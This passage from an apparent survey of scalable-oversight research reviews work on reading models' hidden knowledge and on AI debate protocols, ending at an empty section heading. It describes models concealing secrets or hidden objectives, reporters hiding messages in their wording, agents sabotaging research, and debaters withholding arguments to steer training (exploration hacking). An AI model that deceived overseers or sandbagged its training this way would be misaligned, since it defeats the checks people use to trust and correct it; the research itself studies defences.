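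Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise a more basic difficulty: researchers often cannot tell whether a model is deceiving anyone. They compare some models to a dog that whines to be let out when it only wants to play. The dog may have learned that whining opens the door, without having any idea what its owner believes. Other models may be playing a role. When a prompt cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a guard hiding a security breach from the President, its reply included stage directions describing its posture and steady voice.

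A prompt or further training may also change what the model treats as true. If a model learns to give wrong answers when Bob's name appears, it might still represent the correct answers or have learned that different answers are correct for Bob. The results of Mallen and colleagues favour the first possibility. A probe trained on correct labels could read the truth almost as well from Bob's prompts as from Alice's (0.862 against 0.867). But this shows only that the information is present, and Smith and colleagues would want evidence about how the model uses it before calling a wrong answer a lie.

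Censored models give researchers test cases they did not have to build. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked Chinese models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refused to answer or said something false, but they occasionally told the truth, so they must have had at least some of the knowledge. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, produced 26% of the relevant facts over ten attempts at each question. After the researchers trained it to be honest about unrelated subjects, it produced 73%.

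The facts must have come from the model, because the training data did not mention them. It is less clear that the model had learned to be honest, since ordinary conversation data also made its answers more truthful, perhaps by weakening the censorship. The censored models also judged their own answers nearly as well as an uncensored model did when the researchers presented those answers as another model's work. No technique removed every falsehood.

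This is encouraging for efforts to uncover deliberate concealment, but it doesn't distinguish a translator from a simulator. Well-informed people know what happened in Tiananmen Square, so a model that had only learned to say what such people believe would have improved just as much.

Other forms of honesty training have a similar limitation. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) finds that a model trained to admit its mistakes also becomes more willing to admit to a hidden objective. However, the researchers had written that objective into the prompt, and a model might be less able to describe one it had acquired through training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, which can use the model's internal states to report on it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how good its supervision is, in the hope that it will later behave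 as if an ideal evaluator were watching. This approach is vulnerable to Christiano's counterexample of the reporter that simulates a better observer, since even an ideal human evaluator may not know about the transistors.

### Putting activations into words

The newest reporters are language models that read another model's activations and describe them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples with easily checked answers. The examples included questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after a passage. The researchers then tested whether the oracles could name the secrets of the models that Cywiński's group had built. The training data had included no activations from such models.

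The oracles named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. For the hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. These rates are modest for a safety tool, but the oracles generalised in the way ELK requires. They learned from questions that people could check, and some of what they then reported was absent from the text.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that training an oracle further on activations from secret-keeping models can leave it unable to detect the concept it is supposed to reveal. Trying to specialize a general oracle this way may therefore make it worse.

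A natural language autoencoder is trained without question-and-answer labels. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. A popular idea in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest was similar, but it failed in the worst case because a reporter could hide messages in its wording.

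In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found a more ordinary version of that problem. A description can help the second model by repeating the original text, which tells an auditor nothing new. In their experiments, scores on all the tests of usefulness improved at first. After about 100 of the 500 rounds of training, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for some purposes, such as working out when a book was written. The theory had suggested that descriptions might become less useful even as the reward increased.

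The descriptions still contained knowledge that the model could not easily express. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either, so a stronger supervisor could have checked the answers.

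Auditors have also used these autoencoders without labels to check the results against. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, they found cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. But the autoencoders' descriptions often contain false claims. To reduce these, Bazzani and Mossing added a final phase in which another model rewards claims it can verify as true and penalises those it can verify as false. This made the checkable claims more accurate. Finding out whether the other claims also became more accurate is the original ELK problem.

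Some apparent successes may not involve reading activations. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Li and others showed that a model meant to read another model's activations can solve existing tests from the conversation alone, and that such readers often report their own knowledge instead of the other model's. Testing models that keep a secret word partly addresses this problem, since the models never say the word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that descriptions of the activations name the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text, but a reader might still guess it from the hints there. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead read the difference between the activations of a secret-keeping model and those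 of the model it came from. This revealed the word for most of the models, but the method requires access to the original model.

### Latent adversarial training

The commenter who defended work on ELK against Wentworth cited the 2024 paper *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* as evidence of progress. In latent adversarial training, an adversary disturbs a model's activations to push it towards a chosen bad behaviour, and the model learns to behave well anyway. The researchers measured whether the trained model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safety training), whether the method removed backdoors planted in the model, and whether knowledge they had removed stayed removed.

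These experiments concern a model's behaviour, and people could recognise each failure. They include no reporter and no question on which the labels are wrong. The method would also have little to train against in the case that ELK is about, because it trains a model away from behaviour that someone has identified as bad, and a human simulator's answers are correct in every case that people can check. The paper may well be progress towards the commenter's patchwork of partial safeguards, but it is not evidence that ELK is easier than the theorists think.

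### Which results test the objection

An experiment bears on the objection only if a bad reporter would have given different answers from a good one.

| Experiment | What a bad reporter would have said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on models that err when Bob's name appears | Bob's wrong answers | Mostly as hoped, but later layers sometimes failed |
| A strong model trained on a weak model's labels | The weak model's mistakes | Partly as hoped |
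| Activation oracles reading secret-keeping models | Only what the conversation reveals | As hoped, in a minority of cases for secret words |
| Unsupervised probes with an expert's opinion in the prompt | The expert's opinion | Failed as the objection predicts |
| Guessing a blogger's gender from human labels | People's guesses | Held back by the labels, as the objection predicts |
| Honesty training on censored models | The same facts as a good reporter | No test |
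| Latent adversarial training | Nothing, as there was no reporter | No test |

The failures are clearest where nothing in the training favours truth over other consistent patterns. Reporters trained on correct labels for easier questions often did better than a worst-case argument would suggest. But the main alternative to the truth that they could have learned was usually an artificial quirk or a small model's mistakes, and rarely a detailed representation of what people believe.

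A more direct test would use a subject in which the model is better than its human supervisors and answers can be checked without human judgement. Mathematics is a good candidate, because a proof checker can verify statements that people would misjudge. Researchers could train a reporter on human labels, including the mistaken ones, and see whether it gives the model's answers or the humans' answers on those statements as the model grows. The ELK objection is a better reason to run that experiment than to stop work on reporters.

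## Debate: the theorem, the objection and the repairs

Research on debate began with a proof that the method works under ideal conditions. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and theorists have since been working out how much of the result holds when their computing power is limited.

### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues model the human judge as an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question (as *n*² does, but 2ⁿ does not). They prove that such a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

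The proof builds up from short debates between two systems, usually called Alice and Bob. A judge who hears neither can decide only the problems she can solve herself. If Alice offers evidence, the judge can also decide problems whose answers she can check. If Bob may reply, she can decide whether Alice has a statement to which Bob has no good answer. Each further turn adds another "for some statement" or "for every reply", and a textbook theorem shows that any problem in PSPACE can be written as such a chain of polynomial length.

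Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a calculation with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps, where each step applies the same rule to the current number. They agree on the starting number, but Alice's result is wrong.

1. Alice states the number halfway through, after 524,288 steps.
2. If that number is right, her mistake lies in the second half. If it is wrong, there is a mistake in the first half. Bob names the half that contains a mistake.
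3. Alice states the number halfway through that half, and they continue in the same way.
4. After 20 rounds a single step remains. Both debaters accept the number before it and dispute the number after it, so the judge applies the rule once and sees who is right.

If Alice's result is true, she can answer truthfully throughout, and the last step will be correct whichever halves Bob picks.

The debate requires very little work from the judge but a great deal from Bob, the honest debater. He has to know the correct halfway number in every round. Since he can't predict where the dispute will lead, he must be able to supply the number at any of the million steps. If he picked halves at random and Alice's argument had only one faulty step, he would reach that step about once in a million debates. A computer can easily compute a million steps, but the theorem also covers calculations with 2¹⁰⁰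 steps, which no real debater could carry out. Irving and his co-authors present the result as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that debate demands little of the judge. For any problem debate can decide, the number of bits of the transcript that the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length doubles the number. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should instead centre on learning. This criticism is fair, because a proof that perfect debaters would lead the judge to the truth does not establish that training produces such debaters.

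### An objection from experiments with people

The main objection to debate arose when researchers tried it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. The researchers wanted judges who reasoned carefully but could not work out the answer themselves, so each judge had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

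Dishonest debaters found several ways to mislead the judges, so the researchers changed the rules. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that does not know how the debate continued. Since people can't be copied, they proposed using a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

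They found no rule that stopped one tactic, the obfuscated argument, which is a false argument with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building one in formal logic. To defend a claim X, the debater picks some statement P that seems as likely to be true as false, and then claims:

1. If P is true, X is true.
2. If claim 1 is true, X is true.

The claims "if P, then X" and "if not P, then X" together imply X. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if P is true and the second if P is false. Neither debater knows whether P is true, so neither knows which claim to attack. The debater arguing for X then defends each claim in the same way, using a new statement. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, and if X is false, exactly one of them is false.

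Suppose that one of a thousand subclaims is false and the judge has time to check only one. Her chance of finding the false one is 1 in 1,000, and she would have to check 500 for an even chance. Bob may be certain that the conclusion is false, but he can honestly say only that any given subclaim is 99.9% likely to be true.

The judge can't side with Bob just because he insists that the long argument contains a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument with a thousand steps. Any step she checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one. Trusting such arguments therefore rewards obfuscation, while rejecting them means losing the honest ones too.

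Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with a very large number that a quick test has shown not to be prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still insist that it is prime by claiming that it has no factors below some point and none above it. One of the claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. They doubted that this example would be a problem in practice, since the honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in a proof that the test works. The physics arguments worried them more because honest and dishonest ones looked alike. Even to accept an honest argument, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single small claim.

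This evidence is suggestive but limited. The researchers thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, but a commenter who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Theorists already knew that perfect play might be too hard to compute. The experiments added evidence that people could create this situation deliberately, using ordinary language, and that it was hard to distinguish from honest play.

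The loss in theory is large. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA, roughly those whose answers someone can support with a written argument short enough for an efficient checker to go through. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer from long experience, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check in a reasonable time.

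### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to make the first debater, Alice, write down every step of her reasoning. In the simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), she does this, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks that step. For the calculation above, Alice would write down all 1,048,576 intermediate numbers, and Bob would go through them until he found one that did not follow from the one before.

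Every written step is small enough for Bob to check, so he can always find a mistake if there is one. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as the argument gets longer.

A constant number of human judgements can still be large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover cases in which people disagree, such as a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice might estimate a 75% chance that a person would see a serious flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, human raters examine that study, and Alice wins if roughly 75% of them see the flaw. The proof requires that when human judgements shift slightly, the final answer shifts by at most *K* times as much, and the number of judgements grows with *K*². With *K* = 1, the constants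 in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of a single step. Theorists often choose such constants for convenience, so a practical version might need far fewer.

The length of the written argument is a more basic limitation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post about the same research, explains that a model may have learned quick methods whose steps people cannot judge, and that a version people can judge is much longer. If the model needed a million steps and the version people can judge needed the square of that, Alice would have to write 10¹² steps.

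Debaters could avoid most of this work by expanding only the disputed parts, but that brings back obfuscated arguments, since Alice can again rely on subproblems that neither debater can solve. The post considers letting Bob challenge Alice with related subproblems in which he has planted a solution, so that she has to show she can solve problems of that kind. This works in some examples but not others.

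### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice becomes the "prover", who breaks claims down, and Bob becomes the "estimator", who only assigns probabilities. In the current version, revised in July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward that depends on how much probability he gives to her answer.
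2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. This implies a new estimate for the current claim. Alice gains if it differs from his earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
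4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues with that one. The possible rewards grow in each round.
5. At the end, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. In the original debate, the honest Bob had to choose the faulty subclaim, but here Alice has to find a fault in Bob's estimates.

In the example of the thousand subclaims, exactly one is false. Bob can say this and add that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 99.9% chance of being true, but there is no chance that all of them are. This agrees with his earlier estimate that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing by comparing his estimates. Whichever subclaim she chooses is almost certainly true, in which case Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1 percentage points. She could earn a substantial reward only by finding the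 false one, which she can't do.

Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because separate estimates are not enough. If the judge treated the thousand subclaims as independent, each with a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 37%. That would contradict Bob's earlier estimate, and Alice could collect a reward for the contradiction.

However, the list of combinations soon becomes unmanageably long. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Alice therefore has to reach a thousand subclaims in stages, for instance by splitting a claim in two in each of ten rounds.

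### The stability condition

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument. Suppose Alice's thousand steps are all true and all necessary. Bob says that exactly one is false and that he can't tell which, so he gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice knows that every step is true, but she can only show that his estimate for one of them is off by 0.1 percentage points. The protocol can't distinguish this debate from the one in which Alice was lying.

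Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore restrict their guarantee for an honest Alice to stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being judged wrongly. This must hold even if the errors occur together in the most harmful way. When ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

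| Argument | ρ | Greatest chance of a wrong conclusion if each part has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in which all 1,000 steps must be right | 1,000 | 100% |
| A majority of studies support a drug, 50 to 49 | 50 | 50% |
| A majority of studies support a drug, 600 to 300 | 4 | 4% |
| A majority of three witnesses, who all agree | 1.5 | 1.5% |

In the third row, 150 of the 600 favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. That is a quarter of them, so ρ is 4.

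Alice must also know the correct answer to every subclaim she uses, a condition the paper calls provability. With stability alone, she could mathematically rewrite a fragile argument so that it rested on abundant evidence that nobody could evaluate.

The paper's example of a suitable task is reviewing computer code. Bob may be unable to find the bugs in a long program, but he can often tell where they are likely and ask for tests. If Alice supplies enough tests, her case can survive doubts about any one of them. If she has written tangled code that neither of them understands, Bob can assign low probabilities and she can't show that they are wrong.

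### What the theorem proves

The theorem has one part about usefulness and another about safety:

- **Usefulness:** if Alice answers honestly and has a stable, provable argument, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹, where *d* is the number of rounds in which she breaks down a claim. This holds whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- **Safety:** whatever Alice does, some strategy for Bob limits her average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but by a limited factor.

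The safety part requires neither stability nor provability. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she earns little whether or not they are correct, so the protocol rejects some true answers to avoid rewarding false ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive a result about training from the two parts. If Bob learns to respond well to each of Alice's strategies, and Alice chooses the strategy that does best against such a Bob, she answers all but a fraction 5ε of the questions correctly. The conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4, five rounds and ε = 1%, the result guarantees that Alice is right at least 95% of the time only if stability and provability each fail on no more than about two questions in a million, and training brings both debaters extremely close to their best strategies.

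The proof of the safety part describes a method for constructing Bob's strategy, but the method can't be run because it needs the correct answers to the questions under debate. The theorem therefore shows that a good and reasonably small strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the ones before it. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error and repaired the proof with the present definition. The error shows that the reliability of a theoretical guarantee also depends on someone having checked the proof, and anyone who relies on the 2025 version should check whether their argument still works.

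### Whether the objection still stands

Beth Barnes, who had raised the original objection, commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the forum post that introduced the protocol. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always regarded the problem as one of usefulness. A judge could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes wanted a way to tell which of those arguments were honest. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020.

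Geoffrey Irving agreed. He thought later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so he hoped to see more experiments with people and to build sets of questions designed to reveal such arguments. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, was less convinced by Barnes's assessment and expected most people who knew about obfuscated arguments to find the safety result significant.

The theorem shows that training on debate need not reward obfuscation, provided that training finds a good enough Bob. This addresses one worry about debate, but people who doubted that debate could bring out most of what a model knows have little reason to change their view, because nobody has shown that most important truths have stable arguments.

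Barnes saw two remaining hopes. One was that obfuscated arguments might rarely arise in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find several independent lines of evidence. The other was that a new protocol might identify arguments in which the debaters would know where any flaw was. For example, a mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, which makes a long proof easier to trust than a long list of claims about factors. But Barnes added that even such a protocol would not fully solve ELK, because a model may know things that no argument people can understand would establish.

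There may be a simpler way around the problem for mathematics. Proofs are usually unstable, because one bad step can invalidate the whole argument, but proof-checking software can verify every step. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest having debaters submit formal proofs of mathematical subclaims and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### A better protocol and a matching limit

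In October 2026 several of the same researchers published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob first calculates the sensitivity of her argument, ρ, and she loses immediately if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that affect the conclusion most. He needs to understand the structure of the argument but doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

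If Alice's answer is false, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so over d rounds he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose each claim rests on a majority of 99 papers, ρ is 4, and there are five levels of subclaims. Checking everything would mean checking about 9.5 billion claims, whereas Bob would catch a false answer about once in 1,024 debates. Running about 3,000 debates would raise the chance of catching it to 95%.

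The new guarantee holds for every question, while the earlier one held only on average. This difference matters if a system can search for the rare questions its supervisors get wrong. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

The paper also proves that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better. Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ*ᵈ* human judgements, counting any that Bob predicts. For a single list of a thousand subclaims that must all be true, they would need at least 900 judgements to be right 95% of the time. For this class of protocols, the difficulty first seen in physics debates is now proven. The proof assumes that the only way to learn what a person would say about a claim is to ask them about that claim or predict their answer. It doesn't rule out a Bob who can recognise where mistakes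 tend to be, the possibility behind Barnes's second hope.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), working outside this line of research, arrived at a similar condition in *How to Avoid Debate*. They doubt that developers can count on having two equally able models, one of them truthful, and they design methods in which a single untrusted system proves its answer to a checker. One method works if the answer would stay the same even when a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong, because the checker can then examine a random sample. They also cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation that relies on outside judgements. The obstacle is again a computation whose result depends on every judgement being right.

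In response to the 2020 objection, theorists stopped claiming that real debaters could settle any question in PSPACE. They proved a narrower theorem that assumes the argument is stable, and anyone can calculate stability for a simple argument. Experimenters can now compare questions that have stable arguments with questions that don't, and see whether debate fails where the theorem predicts.

### Gaps in the theory

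All these theorems measure success against human judgement. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of claim, Alice can steer the debate towards it. A commenter on the forum post imagined judges who rate any positive-sounding claim as probable. Irving replied that we need to establish both that people would reach a safe answer if they examined every branch of the argument and that training on debates reproduces that answer. Systematic bias can make the first false, and a better protocol may help with only some kinds of error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* likewise includes robustness to such errors among the things the full argument must establish. The worry is realistic, since Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight.

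Evidence can also be less plentiful than it looks, because six hundred studies may all rely on the same faulty database. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate may not work for loosely defined research tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. The revised definition of stability does allow for shared errors, but the resulting guarantee can be weak. If each study has a 10% chance of being wrong and ρ is 4, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of a wrong majority is at most 40%, however many studies there are.

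*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that most practical arguments contain at least one unstable step. For example, Alice may misinterpret the question at the start, and then no evidence for her answer will help. The institute wants a theorem that treats accidental mistakes more leniently than deliberate ones.

The debaters also have to be well matched. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were much stronger than Bob or very different from him, Irving would expect her to find arguments he couldn't defend against.

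*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters may disclose unwanted information through the transcript even while following the rules and telling the truth.

The results about training assume that each debater plays to win. A model with other aims might withhold its best arguments so that training never reinforces them, a strategy researchers call exploration hacking. UK AISI lists finding a protocol that provably prevents this as an open problem. Using two copies of the same model keeps the debaters well matched, but both might hold back in the same way, leaving the judge with no stronger argument for comparison.

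## Debate: what experiments have shown

The theorems about debate assume that both debaters play well and that their human judges are reliable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) turns those assumptions into claims that a developer would have to support with evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

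### The claims a developer would have to defend

The system in the sketch is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. One copy answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and then developers reset the data centre. Having trained the system by debate, the developer would have to defend four claims:

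1. Training has brought both debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because training continues.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The claim about equilibrium fails if the debaters avoid their best strategies during training. The claim about wrong answers requires human judgements that are right often enough, and a protocol in which obfuscated arguments do not benefit the debater who makes them. Buhl and colleagues hoped that prover-estimator debate would meet the second requirement when the arguments are stable. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind.

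Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes a division of work in which theorists would prove that debaters are honest at equilibrium and experimenters would show that training had reached that equilibrium. Most experimenters have asked the simpler question of whether hearing a debate makes a judge more likely to reach the right answer. Fewer have trained debaters to win, and almost no one has tested the claims about deployment.

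### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and others (2024), is the debate paper that the commenter cited against Wentworth. Two models read a science fiction story and argued over a comprehension question, and a judge who had not read the story chose between their answers. Quanta Magazine reports that AI judges were right 76% of the time when the researchers had optimised the debaters to be persuasive, and 54% of the time without a debate, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

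Much of this advantage probably came from hiding the story from the judge. A judge who has not read it can do little more than guess, so a debater who quotes the relevant passage helps a great deal, even if the judge is no better at spotting a bad argument.

Google DeepMind's *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong, on every kind of task. Its advantage over asking the weak judge directly varied. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate had no significant advantage over asking directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

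The commenter was therefore right that people had made progress by trying, but the progress was narrower than the headline figures suggest. A supervisor of a very capable system will often have all the relevant documents but be unable to tell whether the system's reasoning about them is sound.

### Checking an answer in full view

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate without hiding any information from the judge. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and both argued their positions. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the first model defend its own solution without a critic, an arrangement known as open consultancy.

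The researchers used a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by accepting everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, which could be chance |
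| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, which could be chance |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two critic-judge pairs that showed no gain, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also did much less of their own checking after hearing from a critic, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. In the successful pairs, judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces the faulty reasoning behind it.

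Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the pattern. But the two conditions are easy to check before a training run.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique provided nearly all the benefit, although the 2018 theorem depends on long exchanges. A single critique probably did so well because one good objection settles most of these questions. For example, a critic can refute a program by giving an input on which it fails. Obfuscated arguments arise where no debater can produce such an objection, so the experiment is not evidence about them.

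A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a forum post about the same research, objected that the critic was free to agree, so the set-up lacked the conflict that debate is supposed to provide. The researchers accepted that their version was not adversarial. Their results support giving a judge an independent critic, which is useful but less demanding than a contest that the honest side wins.

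The judge's ability also matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), judges did better in debates as their general ability rose. More capable debaters did not win more often, which is expected when they face each other. This assumes that both debaters try to win.

### What to count as success

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong measure if the aim is to train honest systems. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed whatever the model told her would therefore be right more than 90% of the time, even though she would reward a lie as readily as the truth.

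They propose measuring how much better a system does by telling the truth. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the system has argued for it, and let *p*𝒻 be the probability that she gives to the false answer after the system has argued for that instead. The agent score difference is

log *p*ₜ − log *p*𝒻.

If a judge gives a truthful system's claim a probability of 0.8 and a lying system's claim 0.6, the natural logs of those probabilities differ by about 0.29. A credulous judge gives both claims a probability of 1, so the difference is zero and the system has no incentive to be honest.

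This criticism mainly undermines the comparisons between debate and consultancy. In many experiments the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and a judge who hears both sides should easily beat one who half the time hears only the wrong side. The criticism weakens the results for debate itself less. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever of them is telling the truth, so the new measure is equivalent to a measure of judge accuracy.

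In a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems, debate had the largest agent score difference of the methods tested. Consultancy did worse than having the judge decide without help. The measure depends on models that lie when a prompt tells them to, and a system that had learned to deceive during training might be much better at deceiving the judge.

### People as judges

The safety case depends on reliable human judgement, but people seldom consider a question without prior expectations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate helped human judges, but those judges began with no strong opinion. Someone overseeing an AI system often already knows its answer and that the system is usually right.

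Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to investigate. The group with suggestions got 73% right and the other group 74%. Accepting every GPT-4 answer without research would have got 75% right.

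The research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI system, and took this as support for it. This is a problem for debate too, because an obfuscated argument has no visible flaw, and a judge may take that as support for the argument.

Recchia and colleagues tested debate only in a preliminary experiment and in a very short form. Participants who could chat with a GPT-3.5 model got 69% right. Those who also read one argument for each answer got 73%, and the model alone got 75%. These results provide little evidence about longer exchanges. Recchia later co-wrote *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

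A re-examination of an influential 2022 experiment, in which people who chatted with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone, found that on questions of factual knowledge, the conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter. They averaged 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong answer. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy fails when the model is wrong about something they don't know, which is the case oversight is meant to handle.

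*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports more encouraging results for people. It accounts for what each judge believed before the debate, so answers the judge already knew are not counted as benefits of debate. Judges who started with less confidence benefited more. If weak AI judges are worse than people at changing their minds, experiments that use them in place of people may understate how much debate can help human supervisors. These experiments may also miss errors that only people make.

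### Training prover and estimator

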